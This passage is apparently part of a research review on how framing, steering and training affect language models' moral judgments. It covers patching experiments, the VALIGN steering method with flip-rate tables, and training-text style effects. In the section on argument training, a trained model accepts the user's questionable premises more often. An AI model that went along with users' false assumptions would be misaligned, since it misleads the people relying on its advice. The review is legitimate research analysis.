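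The researchers also intervened in the tuned model. Copying the last token's hidden state at layer 20 from the condemning run into the sympathetic run closed 89% of the gap between the two answers, and copying in the other direction closed 52%. But this transfers everything the model has computed about the text, not only its framing. In a narrower test, they replaced the output of ten attention heads with its average over the dataset. The shift fell from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to ten random heads left it at about 12.4. They chose the ten heads using the same dilemmas they tested on, which exaggerates the effect, but probably not enough to explain such a large drop.

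Framing seems to occupy more than one direction at that stage. Removing the judgment direction at layer 20 shrank the shift by 20%. Removing the four main directions along which the sympathetic and condemning accounts differed shrank it by 76%, compared with at most 23% for four random directions. Steering along one direction would probably miss much of the effect.

#### What the comparison leaves open

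Each account contains morally relevant facts that the other omits. In one example, the sympathetic narrator is a man who sends giants to trample the world, and he reports that every other nation has agreed to exterminate his people. The condemning narrator is a refugee boy whose family the giants crush. In ten further dilemmas, the researchers kept length, style and emotional vocabulary the same, and the shift was still 10.78. They conclude that length and style do not explain the effect. The result also suggests that the content of the accounts matters more than their tone. Instruction tuning may have taught the model to use the case for and against an act, as any good judge should.

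The pretrained version may also not have been answering the question. It had learned to continue text, and its "Yes" or "No" after a long story may have had little to do with the story's content. Researchers could check this by testing whether its lean towards "Yes" differs between plainly good and plainly terrible acts. Other pretrained models do respond to such differences in a suitable format, as the base version of Llama 3 70B did in Raiyan's donation experiment. When the prompt was a sentence to complete, all the pretrained models that Liga and colleagues tested preferred words such as "right" for the better of two acts.

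Sympathetic accounts also swayed nine other instruction-tuned models, with average shifts ranging from 3.60 logits in Llama 3.1 8B to 17.75 in Qwen2.5 32B. But the draft compares versions before and after tuning only for Gemma 3 4B, so its claim about the effect of tuning is based on one model.

In 17 of the 100 dilemmas, the sympathetic account made the tuned Gemma more condemning. In 15 of these, the wrongdoer told the story in the first person. The claim of innocence in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tea case backfired in much the same way. Among the dilemmas not told by wrongdoers, 98% shifted towards "Yes".

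### Whether framing acts late

Hwang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the three small models in their main experiment, comparing cases in which FRAGILE's rewrites flipped a model's choice with cases in which they did not. The two groups looked alike in the early and middle layers and differed sharply in the last few, although the value rewrites produced modest differences from the middle layers on. Hwang and colleagues conclude that framing takes effect late, close to the decision.

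The lens would show a similar pattern wherever in the network the framing acted. Flipped and unflipped cases have different final answers by definition, so they have to separate by the last layer, and the lens is least reliable in the early layers. In the tuned Gemma, patching at layer 20 of 34 transferred most of the difference between the answers, so the information that determined them was present well before the last layer.

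The lens also gave high scores to "immediate" and "instantly" in Mistral after time rewrites, which Hwang and colleagues interpret as a signal of urgency. After vivid rewrites, "tie" scored highly in Llama, which they interpret as ambivalence. But the instructions for the short-term rewrites suggested words such as "immediately", and the prompt listed "tie" as an allowed answer, so the high scores may only reflect words in the models' input.

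### Moral content and the word "morally"

Liga and colleagues asked whether the components that affect moral answers respond to morality at all. They tested 14 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on 227 pairs of short phrases. In one moral pair, for example, one phrase describes comforting a crying child and the other describes mocking the child. Other pairs differ in prudence, manners, craftsmanship or reasoning, and some only describe a better and a worse thing. Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, checked the pairs. The researchers placed each phrase before "is morally" and before "is", then measured the models' preferences from the probabilities of words such as "justified" and "wrong".

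The researchers copied the output of each attention head from the run on the better version into the run on the worse one. An earlier search had picked out ten apparently moral heads in each model. These heads accounted for about the same share of the total effect in moral pairs as in pairs about other norms. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with "morally" (97.5% interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, disabling these heads removed 37% to 39% of the difference in score between acceptable and unacceptable acts, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. The models therefore seem to use much the same mechanism to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut.

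The researchers also searched for moral features with a sparse autoencoder, which describes a hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned set. In Llama 3.2 1B, 91 features at one layer distinguished moral phrases from neutral ones, but they mostly detected the word "morally". When the researchers changed the last word of the neutral prompts to "morally", the average activation of these features rose from 0.001 to 0.096. When they changed the last word of the moral prompts to "typically", it fell from 0.150 to 0.007. Suppressing these features to correct a model's moral judgment might therefore only make the model less responsive to the word "morally".

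The models represent the difference between moral and other norms, but they use it only a little. In seven of the eight models tested this way, removing the direction for moral words lowered the preference for the better act by 2% to 11% in moral pairs, and by less or not at all in the other pairs.

Changing "comforting" to "mocking" changes a relevant fact, so the ten heads help the models respond as they should. If framing affects answers through the same heads, turning them down to suppress framing would also make a model less sensitive to relevant facts. Liga and colleagues did not test rewordings that keep the facts the same, so it is still unclear how much framing depends on these heads.

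### VALIGN

A remedy should make judgments more stable when only the wording changes, without making them less responsive to new facts. Suppose a treatment lowers the flip rate under rewording from 30% to 10%, but also lowers the share of correct changes after a new fact from 80% to 40%. The gap between the two rates shrinks from 50 points to 30, so the treated model is worse at distinguishing new facts from new wording, even though its judgments are more stable.

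VALIGN, the method of Hwang and colleagues, combines an instruction with two changes to the hidden state. It has three steps:

1. The researchers ask the model which values it bases its decisions on, after an instruction to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull. They record the hidden state about two-thirds of the way through the network, remove some variation due to style and call the result the value direction, w.
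2. They subtract the hidden states for original texts from those for time and vividness rewrites. A statistical method then finds the four directions, v₁ to v₄, along which these differences vary most.
3. For each new case, they put the same instruction in the system message, add the value direction to the last token's hidden state, and remove whatever lies along the four framing directions.

In symbols, the third step is

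h* = h + αw

h′ = h* − (h* · v₁)v₁ − (h* · v₂)v₂ − (h* · v₃)v₃ − (h* · v₄)v₄

In a simplified example, a hidden state has only two numbers, and the second represents urgency. The original text produces (3, 2), and a rewrite that sounds more urgent produces (3, 5). Adding a value direction of (1, 0) gives (4, 2) and (4, 5), so the two texts still differ by the same amount. Setting the second number to zero then turns both into (4, 0), which removes the effect of the rewrite. But it would also erase real urgency, as in a text about a patient with only minutes to live.

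The example also shows a weakness of steering. Adding the same direction to both texts doesn't remove the difference between them at that layer, though later layers may shrink or enlarge it. Steering can still reduce flips by pushing every case away from the decision boundary. Liga and colleagues saw a related effect. When they steered all 14 models with a direction for acceptability, the models' evaluation rose for both the better and the worse act.

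#### Flip rates before and after

This table gives the percentage of choices that flipped after a rewrite. The middle column shows the effect of a general instruction in the system message to rely on values, without any change to the hidden state.

| Model and rewrite | Untreated | Instruction only | VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, value | 39.9 | 32.7 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, time | 30.2 | 21.2 | 13.3 |
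| Llama 3.1 8B, vividness | 17.4 | 10.8 | 13.4 |
| Mistral 7B, value | 36.3 | 34.6 | 31.5 |
| Mistral 7B, time | 23.0 | 21.3 | 16.8 |
| Mistral 7B, vividness | 8.6 | 9.7 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, value | 47.2 | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, time | 37.9 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, vividness | 14.0 | 11.9 | 11.3 |

VALIGN lowered every flip rate, by far the most for Llama under value rewrites. Overall, it reduced flips from 28.6% to 13.2% in Llama, from 21.9% to 18.2% in Mistral and from 32.3% to 21.1% in Qwen. The instruction alone lowered Qwen's overall rate almost as much, to 22.0%. The instruction's effect depended on its position, and placing it at the start or end of the ordinary prompt slightly increased flips in Llama and Mistral.

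Hwang and colleagues also removed one component at a time from VALIGN in Llama. When they left out the steering towards the value direction, the flip rate under value rewrites rose to 28.7%, but the rates under time and vivid rewrites stayed about the same. When they kept the steering but did not remove the four framing directions, the rates under time and vivid rewrites were 45.6% and 32.5%, both well above the untreated rates. Steering therefore helped only against value rewrites, and it made the other effects worse unless the framing directions were also removed.

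Treated Llama flipped less often under value rewrites (12.8%) than untreated Llama did under a plain paraphrase (18.0%). The treatment must therefore have done more than cancel the effect of the emphasized value. It may have made the model steadier in general, or less responsive to the text.

#### The cost to accuracy

The accuracy figures make the second possibility worrying. In the role conflicts, choosing at random between the two options would be right half the time. VALIGN lowered Llama's accuracy on framed texts there by 7.9 points under value rewrites, 14.3 under time rewrites and 4.9 under vivid ones, to between 48% and 55%. Mistral's accuracy fell 18.8 points to 42.1% under value rewrites and barely changed under the other two. Qwen's rose by 5.6 points under value rewrites, 16.5 under time rewrites and 1.2 under vivid ones.

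Llama, the model whose flips fell most, thus ended up close to chance. A model whose choices didn't depend on the case would also flip rarely and score about 50%. In medical triage, VALIGN raised Llama's accuracy by 0.2 and 8.2 points under the two kinds of rewrite, but to exactly 50.0% each time. The benchmark includes each case twice, with the options swapped, so a model that always chose "A" would score exactly 50% on the full set. Llama's 50.0% scores may be a coincidence, and counting how often the treated model chose each letter would show whether they are.

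Another explanation for the losses, Hwang and colleagues suggest, is that a model's own values may conflict with the ranking of obligations that counts as correct in the role conflicts. They report no test in which a relevant fact changes. Such a test is especially important here because VALIGN deliberately removes information about time, on which triage depends. Qwen's gains suggest that the method can help some models, but accuracy on framed texts can't show whether those models still respond to changes in a patient's condition.

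### Prompts and steering that made matters worse

Hwang and colleagues report that other remedies increased flips. Instructing the models to evaluate the case objectively raised the overall flip rate to 50.7% in Llama, 52.3% in Mistral and 53.1% in Qwen. Asking for a rationale before the decision raised Qwen's rate to 58.3%, and reframing the case in the third person raised it to 52.8%. Two existing steering methods, CAA and K-CAST, did not reliably reduce flips.

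The results for the prompts are suspicious. The instruction to be objective raised Mistral's flip rate under vivid rewrites from 8.6% to 48.7%. Two unrelated sets of choices between two options would differ about half the time, so the instruction seems to have removed nearly all connection between a model's answers to the original and the framed text. Adding random noise to the hidden states disrupted the answers less, with overall flip rates of about 36% in all three models.

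The way the researchers measured flips may explain some of this. They note that the prompts also change the answers to the original texts. If they compared framed answers given with the prompt to original answers given without it, the flip rate would include the prompt's own effect. They also limited the rationales to 150 tokens, which may have cut some off before the decision. The figures are therefore weak evidence that asking for objectivity makes models more sensitive to framing.

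Random noise lowered the flip rate under time rewrites from 30.2% to 27.0% in Llama and from 37.9% to 26.7% in Qwen. Noise can't have improved the models' understanding of the cases, so a lower flip rate alone doesn't show that a remedy works.

The evidence is better for Chun and Elkins's prompts with explicit rules, because the same models that were unaffected by hardship stories usually changed their decision when a decisive fact changed. However, the rules may not be the reason the models were stable. For dilemmas without an agreed rule, whoever writes such a prompt would also have to decide the moral question in advance.

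Sauter and Schirmer can make a model more or less sensitive to context by changing its internal activity. But their variants add information, so a model made less sensitive may be ignoring facts. The method would remedy framing effects only if it reduced the model's response to rewording more than its response to new facts.

### Training a model to argue well

Training can change a model more permanently than a prompt can. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) started from the premise that a model that argues better will also judge better, and trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both of the duties in each dilemma. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, and wrote eight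 answers each time. It then compared every pair of its answers in both orders. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely, favoured the answers that won these comparisons.

The training made the model more decisive. On the difficult dilemmas in MoralChoice, swapping the two options changed 14.3% of its verdicts before training and 6.6% afterwards. On everyday advice posts, the share of indirect replies fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. Its answers used "must" and "should" more often and gave fewer reasons with "because".

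Other tests showed no such improvement. The model's tendency to side with the narrator, whichever party told the story, barely changed, from 45.3% to 44.0%. Its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The share of replies that accepted the assumptions in the user's question rose from 5.2% to 7.5% when the model scored its own replies. When a larger Gemma model scored the same replies, the rise was 4.3 points, with an interval from 1.5 to 7.0.

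This last result is the basis for calling the trained model "pliable". If a manager asks how to calm customers about a harmless defect, a pliable model gives advice without questioning whether the defect is harmless. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will accept the premise in the prompt because it is the nearest one available. They also didn't test the same case in several wordings, so the experiment doesn't show that training made the model more sensitive to emphasis.

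The order of two options is morally irrelevant, so becoming less sensitive to it is an improvement. But a model can do this by favouring one answer more strongly, without weighing the case any better. The improvement also did not extend to another task. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, swapping the order of the arguments changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

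Four worked examples in the prompt made the untrained model even more consistent. Swapping the options changed only 2.1% of its verdicts, and the model sided with the narrator 26.8% of the time. But it also accepted the user's assumptions in 29.0% of replies and called 32 of 587 clear cases irresolvable, compared with five without the examples. Four arbitrary examples reduced the effect of order almost as much, with swaps changing 4.3% of verdicts, but did not reduce the model's tendency to side with the narrator.

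The training results come from one small model, with a single run of each version. Two variants, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, produced similar gains in consistency, but the resulting models sided with the narrator more often than the main version did. None of the tests measured separately whether the model changes its verdict when, and only when, a relevant fact changes. A training reward could give credit both for keeping the same verdict after a rewording and for reaching the right new verdict after a relevant fact changes.

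### How wording in training texts shifts a model's stance

The wording of training texts can also change which conclusions a model favours. Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tested this in *Assert, don't describe*, using passages about the treatment of animals. For each of ten features of style or content, they wrote 100 pairs of short passages, with the feature present in only one passage of each pair. They then trained separate copies of Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, both pretrained models without instruction tuning, on the 100 passages with the feature and the 100 without it.

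They measured a model's stance with 50 questions, each with two prepared answers, one favouring animal welfare and one acknowledging the concern but reaching another conclusion. The two answers shared most of their vocabulary about animals, so that familiarity with the words would not decide the result. The preference score is the average log-probability per token of the pro-welfare answer minus that of the other answer. The table shows how much higher the score was after training on passages with the feature than on passages without it.

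| Feature | Llama 3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | +0.192 | +0.013 (not significant) |
| Moral vocabulary | +0.174 | +0.073 |
| Emotion words | +0.171 | +0.043 (not significant) |
| Evaluative adjectives | +0.164 | +0.039 (not significant) |
| Narrative structure | +0.162 | +0.029 |
| Severe harm | +0.103 | +0.110 |
| Immediate present | +0.069 | +0.069 |
| Concrete sensory detail | −0.064 | −0.072 |
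| Hedging | −0.142 | −0.095 |

The tenth feature, first-person narration, had no significant effect on either model. An effect of 0.192 means the probability per token of the pro-welfare answer rose by about 21% relative to the other answer. These shifts could seldom switch a model's choice to the pro-welfare answer, because both models already preferred that answer on 48 of the 50 questions before the extra training.

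Brazilek and Dunn advise people who write about animal welfare to assert a position instead of describing a scene neutrally. But training Llama on passages that expressed certainty made it less favourable to animals than the original model, though more favourable than training it on tentative passages did. Only moral vocabulary, evaluative adjectives and severe harm raised Llama's score above the original model's. The five repetitions of each experiment used the same passages, so they show how much the training process varies but not whether other passages would have the same effect.

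Several features changed the facts as well as the wording. In the severe harm example, a trapped animal is bleeding from deep cuts, while in the matched passage it is resting without distress. In another pair, neglecting the animal is cruel in the moral version, while leaving it there risks an obstruction in the neutral one. If a model learns different lessons from these passages, the cause may be the facts rather than the style. Narrative structure is closer to a salience transform, and its effect was much smaller in Mistral than in Llama.

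The experiment measured a lasting change in stance, not sensitivity to prompt wording. A model trained on emotional passages might favour animals more in every case, yet give the same answer whether a case is described vividly or plainly. Testing the trained copies on reworded cases, and on cases with changed facts, would show whether the style of training texts also affects how easily wording sways a model.
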